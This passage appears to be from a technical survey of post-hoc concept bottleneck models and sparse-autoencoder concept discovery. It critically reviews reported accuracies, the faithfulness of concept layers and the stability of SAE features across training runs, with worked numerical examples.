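A hospital may have a working x-ray classifier but no concept labels for its x-rays and no means to retrain the network. A post-hoc CBM can work without either. It keeps the network's weights frozen and takes the activations a(x) from a late layer, usually the last one before the class scores. A concept layer, usually a matrix W with one row per concept, converts these activations into concept scores c = W a(x), and a small classifier f predicts the class from those scores.

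The original weights stay fixed, but the final classifier is new, so the weights in f explain the combined model and not the original network. In one ImageNet example below, the original network classifies 76.1% of images correctly and the version with a concept layer 72.0%, so the two disagree on at least 4% of the images.

Freezing the network also limits how well the concept layer can detect concepts. In the comparison from the previous section, Koh and colleagues got worse concept predictions from ordinary networks than from CBMs, even with true concept labels for training. A post-hoc CBM usually lacks such labels, but it can learn the concepts from a labelled dataset made for another purpose, or from labels that a second model produces for the task's own images.

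### Borrowing a labelled dataset

Yuksekgonul and colleagues take the first route. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run images from a labelled collection such as Broden through the frozen network and record the activations.
2. Fit one CAV per concept. These vectors become the rows of W.
3. Run the task's own training images through the network and compute their concept scores.
4. Train a linear classifier from these scores to the classes, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero.

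The fourth step uses the class labels that the task already has, so nobody has to label a task image with concepts.

The concept vectors can also come from text. CLIP, a vision-language model, has one encoder for images and another for text, trained so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. The text encoder's output for "striped" can then serve as the vector for that concept. But *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) points out that this works only if the frozen network is CLIP's own image encoder. The hospital's classifier has different activations, so a CLIP text vector has no meaning in its activation space.

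Yuksekgonul and colleagues state that they can add a concept layer to any neural network without loss of performance. Oikarinen and colleagues counter that accuracy often drops considerably unless the model has a second path from the activations to the class to supply what the concepts miss. With that path, the prediction depends only partly on the concepts.

### Letting a second model label the task images

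Label-free CBM, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, works with any image network and needs no concept labels from people. It gets even the list of concepts from a model:

1. For each class, ask the language model GPT-3 for the features that matter most for recognising it, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.
2. Delete concepts that are longer than 30 characters, nearly identical to a class name or to another concept, or apparently absent from the training images.
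3. For every training image and every remaining concept, compute how well CLIP's numbers for the image match those for the phrase. These scores are the surrogate labels. Fit W so that each concept's scores across the training images follow CLIP's, and drop concepts for which the match on other images is poor.
4. Train a linear classifier on the concept scores, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

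In step 3, Oikarinen and colleagues standardise both sets of scores, cube them and compute the cosine similarity. A score two standard deviations above the mean becomes 8, while a score half a standard deviation above the mean becomes 0.125. The fit therefore depends mostly on the images with the highest CLIP scores for the concept.

Srivastava and colleagues (2024) say in *VLG-CBM* that the resulting concepts often don't match the image. Their method, also called VLG-CBM, replaces CLIP's similarity scores with the output of Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws a box around whatever a phrase describes. A language model again proposes the concepts. The surrogate label for "beak" is 1 if the detector draws at least one "beak" box with confidence above a fixed threshold, and 0 otherwise. The concept layer then learns to predict these labels from the frozen network's activations.

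A third option is to ask a model whether the concept is present in the image and use the probability of "yes" as the label. Generating both concepts and labels with models has spread quickly. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) calls this a standard solution where human supervision is unavailable, and uses it to build its own models.

### Reported accuracy and cost

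Oikarinen and colleagues compared class accuracy on five datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. They took the figures for post-hoc CBMs, and for the ordinary classifier on CIFAR, from others' reports.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 88.8% | 70.1% | 76.7% | 48.6% | 76.1% |
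| The same with a sparse final layer | 83.0% | 58.3% | 76.0% | 38.5% | 74.4% |
| Post-hoc CBM, concepts from labelled images | 70.5% | 43.2% | 59.6% | – | – |
| Post-hoc CBM, concepts from text | 84.5% | 56.0% | – | – | – |
| Label-free CBM | 86.4% | 65.1% | 74.3% | 43.7% | 72.0% |

Label-free CBM is 2 to 5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary classifier, but on three datasets it beats a version of that classifier with a sparse final layer. Building one took between a few minutes and 20 hours on a single graphics processor. Most of that time went to computing and saving the activations of the frozen network and CLIP. Once these were saved, training took under four hours on every dataset.

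Of these results, only those for ImageNet and CUB concern explaining an existing classifier, because the frozen network was already trained on the task. For Places365, the frozen network was trained on ImageNet, and for CIFAR it was CLIP's image encoder. In both cases, the concept layer was part of a new classifier built on general-purpose features.

Srivastava and colleagues report VLG-CBM's accuracy under a stricter limit: an average of five concepts per class can contribute to the answer. At that limit, VLG-CBM beat the existing methods they tested by 4.27% to 51.09% on five benchmarks. The limit is meant to control information leakage, which is a greater risk for wide concept layers.

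### Why meaningless concepts score almost as well

These accuracies don't measure whether the score named "striped" responds to stripes. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues filled W with random numbers, scaled each row to length 1, froze W and trained only the final classifier. They repeated this with wider and wider layers on CUB, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Elements, the synthetic shapes dataset from an earlier section.

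As the layer widened, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no concept layer. Layers with named concepts did only slightly better than random layers of the same width, whether the concepts came from Broden, a language model or a database of general knowledge.

Random scores can do this because they preserve the activations. Suppose a layer has three neurons but its activations vary in only two ways, so that every image gives (z₁, z₂, z₁ + z₂) for some z₁ and z₂. Let the original zebra score be 2a₁ + a₂ + a₃, and let two random concepts be

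s₁ = a₁ − a₂ + 2a₃ = 3z₁ + z₂

s₂ = 2a₁ + a₂ − a₃ = z₁.

These are two equations with two unknowns, so s₁ and s₂ determine z₁ and z₂, and therefore all three activations. The zebra score becomes 2s₁ − 3s₂. An image with activations (1, 2, 3) has s₁ = 5 and s₂ = 1, and both formulas give a zebra score of 7. If someone had named the random concepts "striped" and "hooved", the explanation would be that stripes raise the zebra score and hooves lower it, and the model would be exactly as accurate as before.

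The same argument works for d neurons whose activations vary along only m directions. K random concepts give K equations with m unknowns, which almost always have a unique solution if K is at least m. Let the columns of U be the m directions, P the matrix of random concepts and G the weights of the original final layer. The classifier

f(c) = G U (PU)† c

then reproduces the original class scores exactly, where † stands for the pseudoinverse, the matrix that solves the equations.

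Real activations don't lie on a flat subspace like this, but evidence suggests they lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons. For such surfaces, a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random projections approximately preserve the distance between any two points. The number of projections needed grows in proportion to the dimension of the surface but only with the logarithm of d. Recovering the activations may then take a more flexible classifier than a weighted sum. Still, when Schmalwasser and colleagues reconstructed the activations from random concept scores with a linear decoder, the error fell steadily as the layer widened.

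Class accuracy can't show whether the named concepts are meaningful, because a wide layer of accurate concept detectors and a wide layer of random scores would both preserve the information in the activations. This also makes comparisons between methods harder to interpret, since a method with more concepts has an advantage whatever the concepts mean. Label-free CBM used 4,505 concepts on ImageNet and computed their scores from 2,048 activations, less than half as many. An unrestricted linear classifier could reproduce the original model from 4,505 random scores.

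A strict limit on the number of concepts per class makes it harder to recover the model's activations from the concept scores. In the toy case, a classifier restricted to one of the two random scores can't reproduce the zebra score. This is a good reason to prefer accuracy at five concepts per class to accuracy without a limit. But a limit addresses only that problem, and can't correct a concept layer that learned from the wrong labels or images.

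### How far a borrowed dataset can mislead

Under covariate shift, a CAV for "striped" fitted on photographs of shirts and wallpaper may not detect stripes on zebras. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt an inequality from the theory of domain adaptation to limit the damage:

J_task ≤ J_aux + ½ d + Ω + λ.

J_task is the average error of the concept scores on the task's images, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (always wrong), and J_aux is the same error on the borrowed dataset. The divergence d measures how different the two sets of images are, from 0 to 2. Ω accounts for the limited number of images, and λ is the lowest combined error that any single concept layer can achieve on the two sets.

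To estimate d, the analyst trains a simple classifier to tell borrowed images from task images by their activations, and measures its error rate e on held-out images. The estimate is

d = 2(1 − 2e).

The distance d is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance (e = 0.5) and 2 when it makes no errors. None of this needs concept labels for the task.

The bound is seldom informative. Suppose the classifier misclassifies 5% of the images, so d = 2(1 − 0.1) = 1.8, and half of that is 0.9. Even if the concept layer is perfect on the borrowed dataset, the inequality only guarantees an error of at most 0.9 on the task, plus the other two terms, while flipping a coin gives 0.5. The guarantee can be better than a coin flip only if the classifier misclassifies more than a quarter of the images, and two collections from different sources will rarely be that similar.

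So d is mainly useful for ranking candidate datasets. If one dataset gives e = 0.05 and another gives e = 0.2, their divergences are 1.8 and 1.2, and the second is the better choice, other things being equal. The ranking can be wrong because the classifier may rely on a harmless feature. For example, a coloured border around every borrowed image would push d towards 2 even if it had no effect on the CAV for stripes.

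Schmalwasser and colleagues also drop λ as negligible, arguing that a concept has the same meaning in both datasets. That doesn't quite follow, because even though a shared meaning guarantees one correct labelling, a single row of weights may not be able to produce it from both sets of activations.

In their tests, d correlated with the measured change in concept error between datasets, at above 0.9 for pairs of Elements datasets and above 0.85 for pairings of CUB and Broden, after they had matched names such as "bill" and "beak". The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the correlation comes from how they built the test. To imitate a task without concept labels, they took the positive examples of each concept from one dataset and the negative examples from the other. A classifier can separate these by recognising the dataset instead of the concept, and it will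 then fail on the task precisely when the datasets are easy to tell apart.

### A test with known concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements to check concept scores directly. They trained a network on images with several objects, froze it, and added concept layers for a new task, classifying single objects into 36 classes.

They then computed the class from the concept scores in two ways. The trained classifier learned from the scores, as in any post-hoc CBM, and could adapt to errors in them. The oracle was a fixed rule that gives the right class when the concepts are right. It can't adapt, so it does well only if the scores measure the concepts they are named after. Guessing would give it about 0.03.

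| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Trained classifier | Oracle rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed images: the task's own kind | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Borrowed images: several objects, all with the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Borrowed images: several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Borrowed images: visually distant patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
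| Task images, true labels with 25% random noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Task images, CLIP labels | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 (another vision model) | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Task images, Grounding DINO labels | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

With the visually distant patterns, the trained classifier gets every image right, while the oracle gets about one in five. A user who looked only at class accuracy would think the explanation was flawless. With Grounding DINO labels, the trained classifier is again perfect, but the oracle is barely better than chance.

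Concept accuracy is also a poor guide, because most concepts are absent from any single image. If the 36 classes are all the combinations of shape, colour and texture, there are at least ten concepts, of which each image has three. A layer that always answered "absent" would then be right at least 70% of the time but give the oracle no useful information. This could explain Grounding DINO's 0.85, and it fits Schmalwasser and colleagues' observation that Grounding DINO struggled to find these concepts at all. In the second row, by contrast, concept accuracy is 0.70 and the oracle is almost perfect. That layer probably ranks the concepts correctly but puts the cut-off between "absent" and "present" in the wrong place.

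Checking the concept layer against its own surrogate labels does not help either. The layer trained on CLIP labels agreed with CLIP 79% of the time and with the truth 56% of the time. The layer trained on randomly corrupted labels agreed with those labels only 75% of the time but was nearly always right. This is a problem for studies that have no other labels to compare with. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects how the model reasons. They use CLIP and a text model to label the concepts in news articles and photographs, and treat these labels as the truth when they measure how well their model detects the concepts, so a model could pass the test and still be wrong about what the photographs show.

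In the Elements test, Schmalwasser and colleagues also compared each learned concept direction with a reference direction fitted on true labels. For the layer with random noise, the directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02, yet the layer's concepts were 98% accurate. The similarity for the CLIP layer was slightly higher, at 0.05. The cause is unknown. Perpendicular directions can give real images nearly the same scores when the activations vary in few ways, as with the two "chair" vectors in an earlier section. The different procedure used to fit the reference directions may also have lowered the similarity. Whatever the cause, a low similarity in this test is not evidence that a layer is unfaithful.

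The test is also unusually hard for models trained on photographs, because its images show geometric shapes on a white background. Schmalwasser and colleagues themselves attribute Grounding DINO's failure to this mismatch. The oracle's 0.04 proves that a classifier can be perfect even when the concepts it uses are useless, but it doesn't estimate how bad the concepts are for birds or x-rays.

### Why systematic errors are worse than random ones

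Random errors in a quarter of the labels did almost no harm, but CLIP's errors did a great deal. An example with two activations shows why. Let b be 1 if a photograph shows a boat and w be 1 if it shows water, and suppose the training set has equal numbers of boats on water, boats on trailers, empty lakes and empty fields.

First, let the labelling model answer "boat" whenever it sees a boat or water. It mislabels only the empty lakes, a quarter of the images. The weighted sum that best fits these labels is

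boat score = 0.25 + 0.5b + 0.5w.

Water now counts as much as a boat, so an empty lake and a boat on a trailer both score 0.75, and no cut-off can separate them.

Now let the labelling model be wrong for a random quarter of the images instead. The average label is 0.75 for photographs with a boat and 0.25 for those without, whether or not there is water. With enough images, the best fit is

boat score = 0.25 + 0.5b.

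With a cut-off at 0.5, this is right for every photograph, although the labels it learned from were wrong just as often.

Schmalwasser and colleagues generalize this. For the usual linear concept layers, the fit to the surrogate labels c̃ is also the best fit to the true labels c if and only if the average of (c̃ − c)·aⱼ over the task's images is zero for every activation aⱼ. This condition holds when the surrogate labels are right or when their errors are unrelated to anything the network computes. For the empty lakes, w = 1 whenever the surrogate label is wrong, so the condition fails.

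Strictly speaking, random flips also violate it. They lower the average label where there is a boat and raise it where there is none, which reduces the weight on b from 1 to 0.5. But the answers stay the same because the flips don't move any weight to water.

Random errors also need many images to cancel out. In the previous section, flipping 10% of the labels at random seriously damaged a CBM for birds. That whole network learned from few photographs per species and could fit individual labelling mistakes. A concept layer on frozen activations has far fewer weights to fit, and the concepts in Elements are simple. Random noise may therefore do more harm in practice than the Elements result suggests.

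Schmalwasser and colleagues measured how systematic the errors are by correlating them with the activations. They found significant correlations for CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO, both on Elements and for the first 50 concepts in CUB. CUB consists of real photographs, but its human labels also contain errors, some of which are probably systematic too.

The measure is less convincing as a way to choose a labelling model. On Elements, the average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, and Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that Grounding DINO is preferable by this criterion. The models' oracle scores, in the same order, were 0.04, 0.54 and 0.78, which gives the opposite ranking. The differences in correlation are tiny, and an average of correlations ignores how large the errors are. The measure also requires true concept labels, and anyone who has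 those can count the errors for each concept, separately for images with and without it.

### Correcting surrogate labels with a few human ones

If checking a concept layer requires some true labels, those labels might as well help to train it. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) propose VH-CBM, which combines a vision model with a small number of human labels. They suspect that such models label individual images unreliably but still place similar images close together.

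VH-CBM therefore ignores what CLIP or DINOv3 makes of a phrase and uses only the list of numbers z that the model computes for each image. People label the concepts in a few images, and a Gaussian process spreads these labels to the rest. This is a statistical method that predicts a value for a new image from labelled images nearby, and gives an uncertainty that grows with the distance to them. The similarity between images z and z′ is

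α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²),

where α sets the scale of the scores and ρ how far a label's influence reaches. A linear classifier, trained on all the task's images, then predicts the class from the concept scores. The uncertainty also shows which concepts are worth asking people about next.

Debole and colleagues started with 40 labelled images and added 60 in each of five rounds, for 340 in total. They simulated the annotators using existing labels from four datasets: Shapes3d (computer-generated objects), CelebA (celebrity faces), Derma (skin lesions) and CUB. The table shows how well each model detects the concepts, measured by the F1 score, which penalises both missed concepts and false alarms. The VH-CBM in the table uses CLIP.

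| Dataset | Images with human labels | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | CBM trained on 340 labelled images | VH-CBM | CBM trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.71% | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Derma | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The gain over the better of the two methods without human labels is 0.34 on Shapes3d, 0.25 on skin lesions and 0.11 on faces, but only 0.03 on birds. VLG-CBM already detects the bird concepts well, so Grounding DINO's labels can be useful on some natural photographs, even though it fails almost completely on Elements. The other results suggest that the main warning of Schmalwasser and colleagues also holds outside their synthetic test. On CelebA, Label-free CBM predicts the class almost perfectly, with an F1 score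 of 0.99, from concepts that score 0.58.

VH-CBM's concept probabilities are also better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.02 to 0.04 on all four datasets, compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for the three methods that rely on surrogate labels alone. A user can therefore treat a concept probability near 0.5 as a sign that someone should check the image. The previous section's method of correcting uncertain concepts depends on this.

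The human labels seem to matter more than the Gaussian process. A linear classifier fitted to the same image embeddings, with the same number of labelled images, did as well as VH-CBM or better in two of the eight combinations of dataset and vision model. Two of the datasets also make the task easier than usual. The skin lesion "concepts" are seven diagnoses, and the class is whether the lesion is malignant, which follows from the diagnosis. In CUB, if the 112 attributes come from the species table, as in most work, one labelled bird has the same attributes as every other bird of that species, so a vision model that groups birds by species makes it easy to predict the attributes of the rest.

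Even 340 bird images can require as many as 38,080 concept labels, compared with about 540,000 for the full training set. For the ten knee x-ray concepts, 340 images would require 3,400 labels instead of 363,690. At half a minute per label, a radiologist could finish the 3,400 in a few working days.

That effort would give the hospital a new classifier, because VH-CBM predicts from CLIP or DINOv3 image embeddings, not from the hospital's own network. The same 3,400 labels could instead be used to train a concept layer on that network's activations, with some held back for testing. Debole and colleagues did not try this, and CLIP's embeddings may be better suited to spreading labels than the activations of a network trained only to grade x-rays.

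## Discovering concepts without labels and naming them afterwards

The methods described so far can only test concepts that someone has already listed. If a skin lesion classifier relies on a pattern that no dermatologist has thought to name, no CAV will reveal it. Unsupervised discovery can find such a pattern, but the analyst then needs labels to check whether the name they give it is accurate.

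### From clusters to sparse autoencoders

In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues introduced Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), the method from the first section that groups image segments with similar activations. For "zebra", the segments come in several sizes and might show a patch of stripes, a leg or a tuft of grass. ACE then uses each group as the concept images for a CAV and its TCAV score.

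Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE by painting important segments grey and measuring the loss of accuracy. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, consider such tests unreliable because the grey patch may not remove the concept cleanly, and a network can behave unpredictably on images unlike those it was trained on.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, treat ACE and several later methods as versions of one problem. Each method looks for a dictionary of directions d₁, …, dₘ and writes an input's activations a as approximately

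h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₘdₘ.

ACE puts each segment in one group, even if the segment shows both stripes and grass, so one weight is 1 and the others are 0. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows several non-zero weights. Its encoder computes the weights from the activations, and its decoder adds up the weighted directions. Each direction with its weight is a feature, which is active when the weight is above 0.

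De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, use a standard version. If â is the decoder's reconstruction of a, training minimises the average over all inputs of

‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ hⱼ.

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. Suppose a photograph has the activations (3, 4) and λ is 0.1. With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the weights are 3 and 4, so the penalty is 0.7. With the direction (0.6, 0.8), the only weight is 5, so the penalty is 0.5. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the direction (0.6, 0.8) if many images lie along it. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the weights smaller. Another common version, the TopK SAE, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest weights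 for each input.

### One feature from discovery to test

De Santis and colleagues trained a network to sort skin lesions into seven classes and then looked for concepts in its activations. One of the resulting concepts has the name "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Their procedure has five steps:

1. **Discovery.** Train an SAE on the network's activations for about 10,000 images, and discard features that are almost never active.
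2. **Naming.** For each remaining feature, show the multimodal model GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. GPT-4.1 proposes a short name. Merge features whose names mean nearly the same thing.
3. **Labelling.** Give GPT-4.1 the name and the 25 most activating images, and have it mark the concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images. Half of these activate the feature and half don't.
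4. **Fitting.** Fit a post-hoc CBM to the frozen network, using these labels to train its concept layer.
5. **Use.** In one test image, the finished model wrongly detected the nests and answered "basal cell carcinoma". Setting that concept to zero changed the answer to the correct class.

De Santis and colleagues include the third and fourth steps because they consider a concept name "only a hypothesis" about what the feature does. Their finished model therefore doesn't use the SAE feature itself. If GPT-4.1 misnames a feature, the new concept score may match the name but not the pattern in the original network.

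Concepts do seem to be misnamed sometimes. Some concepts for "melanocytic nevus", a common mole, had names about skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that highlighting the skin around the mole misled GPT-4.1.

Testing a name against the original feature also takes labelled images, and a sample with equal numbers of active and inactive images can confirm that the feature responds to the named concept while understating how often it misses that concept. Suppose a feature named "nest" is active in 500 of 10,000 images. Nests appear in 450 of those 500 and in 25 of another 500 drawn at random from the rest. The feature agrees with its name on 92.5% of these 1,000 images. But if 5% of all 9,500 inactive images show nests, the feature misses 475 of the 925 nest images in the dataset, which is more than half.

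De Santis and colleagues report that the new concept layer achieves an average AUC of 90% on birds, 81% on skin lesions and 89% on ImageNet. The worst tenth of the lesion concepts average 67%. GPT-4.1 supplied the test labels too, and De Santis and colleagues warn that high scores show only that the concepts are consistent and learnable.

### Whether the same features come back

If an SAE finds the concepts a network uses, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on language models by changing only the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximise average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner,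 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the older language model GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in another run. They also used a threshold of 0.7, but compared only the decoder directions.

| Study | Network and SAE | Features | Overlap between seeds |
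|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, TopK | about 33,000 | 42% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, TopK | about 131,000 | 30% shared |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, TopK | 16,384 | 75% average chance of reappearing; 52% of features return in nearly every run, 10% in almost none |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, sparsity penalty | 16,384 | 81% return in nearly every run, 0.3% in almost none |

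The looser matching rule may explain part of the higher overlap for GPT-2. The size of the SAE also matters, because overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose added features in their tests on Pythia. Extra runs can also continue to yield new features. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

SAEs for image networks also vary between training runs. Fel and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2, a vision model, and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 between matched features from different seeds. They infer, as a first approximation, that half of the concepts remain and half are new. The average alone doesn't establish this, because it would also be 0.5 if every matched pair had a similarity of 0.5. Changing 5% or 10% of the data had a similar effect to changing the seed.

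A feature can have a convincing name and still not appear in a second SAE. One Pythia feature responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicts which texts activate the feature. The feature's closest match in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and was described as responding to characters inside longer words. An analyst who had trained only the second SAE would probably not have reported the legal concept.

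Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of those features could still score highly, although the network had learned nothing. Retraining the SAE with different seeds rarely produced the same features, which revealed a problem that the description scores could miss.

### Why features change, and how much it matters

Two SAEs can disagree even if they describe the same part of the activation space. Suppose some activations vary in three dimensions and are equally common in every direction. One SAE can use the three axes and their opposites as its features. Another can use

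(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

and their opposites. Each set consists of perpendicular directions of length 1, so both reconstruct every activation exactly, and by symmetry they have the same average penalty. But the highest similarity between a feature of the first SAE and one of the second is 2/3, or 0.67. By the usual rule, the two SAEs have no features in common.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they covered similar directions from run to run. They confirmed in a synthetic test that such a structure is enough to make features unstable, though they don't claim it explains every unstable feature.

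The unstable features also contribute less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features from the SAE's reconstruction did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio they chose because unstable features are active less often. The instability therefore matters less for reconstructing the activations as a whole than for a claim about one named feature.

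The original sparsity penalty gives more stable features than TopK but explains less of the variance in the activations. In GPT-2, the SAE in the last row of the table explained 83%, against 89% for the TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues required every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one. This made SAEs about as stable as older methods such as clustering, and the version that allows small deviations reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs did. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, kept the ones most likely to recur and trained briefly from there, with almost no loss in reconstruction.

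More data also helps, but good reconstruction is not a reliable sign that an SAE has had enough. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). They used Paulo and Belrose's rule to compare the features with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one TopK variant, 2% of the features matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's.

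These percentages may be too high for independent runs. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the feature has the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on less data eventually find the same features, but the proof requires, among other conditions, that there be a single best set of features. The three-dimensional example above violates that condition.

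### Whether the concepts reproduce the model's output

Kumar and Ahuja call an explanation completely faithful if a surrogate, a rule that turns the explanation's concepts into outputs, reproduces the model's output for every input. Unlike the earlier definition of a faithful concept layer, this one doesn't involve the concepts' names.

Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses the simplest rule a reader might apply. It multiplies the strength of each concept in the image by the concept's stated importance for a class and adds up the products to get the class score. The rule has no fitted parameters, so it can't compensate for meaningless concepts the way the retrained classifiers in the previous section did.

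SURF then compares these scores with the model's own, both directly and after converting them into probabilities. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all classes. If the model gives 0.9 to "zebra" and 0.1 to "horse", and the surrogate gives 0.6 and 0.4, the error is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, even though both predict "zebra".

Kumar and Ahuja first checked SURF on explanations of known quality. The perfect explanation, made up of the weights in the model's own final layer, had an error of 0. Making the importances random raised the error to 0.86, and making the concepts random too raised it to 0.88. An older measure ignores the importances, so it still gave a perfect score when they were random. SURF doesn't measure whether people can understand an explanation, so it gave a perfect score to a list of weights that nobody could read as concepts.

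They then tested seven methods, not including ACE, on an object classifier with about 100 classes, with five concepts per class:

| Method | How it finds concepts | Same answer as the model | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 0.2% | 0.93 |
| ConceptSHAP | Directions chosen to preserve accuracy | 6.3% | 0.88 |
| CRAFT | Repeated matrix factorisation | 90.6% | 0.88 |
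| ICE | Matrix factorisation | 98.9% | 0.63 |
| MCD | Groups of directions | 99.4% | 0.43 |
| HU-MCD | Groups of directions, with image segmentation | 99.7% | 0.38 |
| SAE | Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.20 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. This is fair for most of them but harsh on the SAE, which almost always gives the same answer as the model. How much probability error is acceptable depends on what the user wants to know. SURF also penalises scores that are correct up to a constant factor, and some methods' importances may not be meant as multipliers. But scale can't fully explain the poor results, because even the SAE's ranking of the classes had a correlation of only 0.37 with the model's.

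These results apply only to the final layer. Using more concepts doesn't always help. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily.

### Building a classifier from discovered features

An analyst can avoid asking readers to reconstruct the output by making the discovered concepts part of a new classifier, as De Santis and colleagues do with M-CBM, the procedure that produced the "ovoid nests" concept. They keep explanations short by limiting the number of contributing concepts, which is how many it takes, on average, to account for 95% of the contributions to a class score. The table compares accuracies at a limit of five, with Label-free CBM from the previous section as an alternative:

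| Task | M-CBM concepts | Original classifier | Label-free CBM | M-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 278 | 76.67% | 58.08% | 73.70% |
| Skin lesions | 73 | 79.37% | 61.44% | 72.75% |
| ImageNet | 2,648 | 76.15% | 62.20% | 72.18% |

M-CBM scores 3 to 7 percentage points below the original classifier. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for ImageNet. De Santis and colleagues average the M-CBM results over three seeds but reuse the same annotations each time. The small spread they report, at most 0.21 points in the results above, therefore excludes the variation that training a new SAE would add.

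They also tested whether accuracy depends on the concepts' meaning by replacing the bird concepts with random words. M-CBM's real concepts were more accurate than random words at limits of three to five concepts, but about equally accurate at limits of ten or more. For VLG-CBM, random words came close to the original classifier's accuracy with an average of only 1.5 contributing concepts. VLG-CBM labels each concept only on images of the classes assigned to it, so a concept that can be present only in crow pictures is almost a label for "crow". Limiting the number of concepts can't prevent this kind of leakage.

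In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) aim for a smaller set of concepts. They start with a frozen network, an SAE and a teacher, which is an ordinary classifier on top of the same network. In each round, AnyBottle finds the images on which the concepts chosen so far reproduce the teacher's scores worst. It searches those images for regions that the teacher relies on and the chosen concepts miss, then adds the SAE feature that best accounts for the remaining difference. On a ten-class set of photographs, the eleventh round added a concept for a toothed chain, which helped with chainsaws, and the fifteenth added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

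Across six image datasets, AnyBottle chose 145 concepts on average and was 0.4 points less accurate than the teacher. Skin lesions were harder, and AnyBottle needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its final accuracy. On two text datasets, it used 94 and 100 concepts and came within 0.2 points of a trained teacher. On the image datasets, using randomly selected SAE features (231 on average) gave accuracy only 2.1 points below the teacher's, so high accuracy is weak evidence that a method selected the right concepts.

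Stammer and colleagues trained a new classifier as the teacher for the image experiments, so the results don't show how well AnyBottle would explain a model already in use. M-CBM is closer to that situation, because its SAE works on the activations of the classifier that M-CBM is meant to approximate.

Stammer and colleagues judged the image concepts by whether the images that most activate a concept resemble each other in meaning. AnyBottle did better than existing concept bottleneck models in 22 of 24 comparisons. Such resemblance is useful evidence that a concept has a single meaning, but not that its name is correct. If a feature's top images all show boats on water, they resemble each other whether the feature responds to the boats or to the water.

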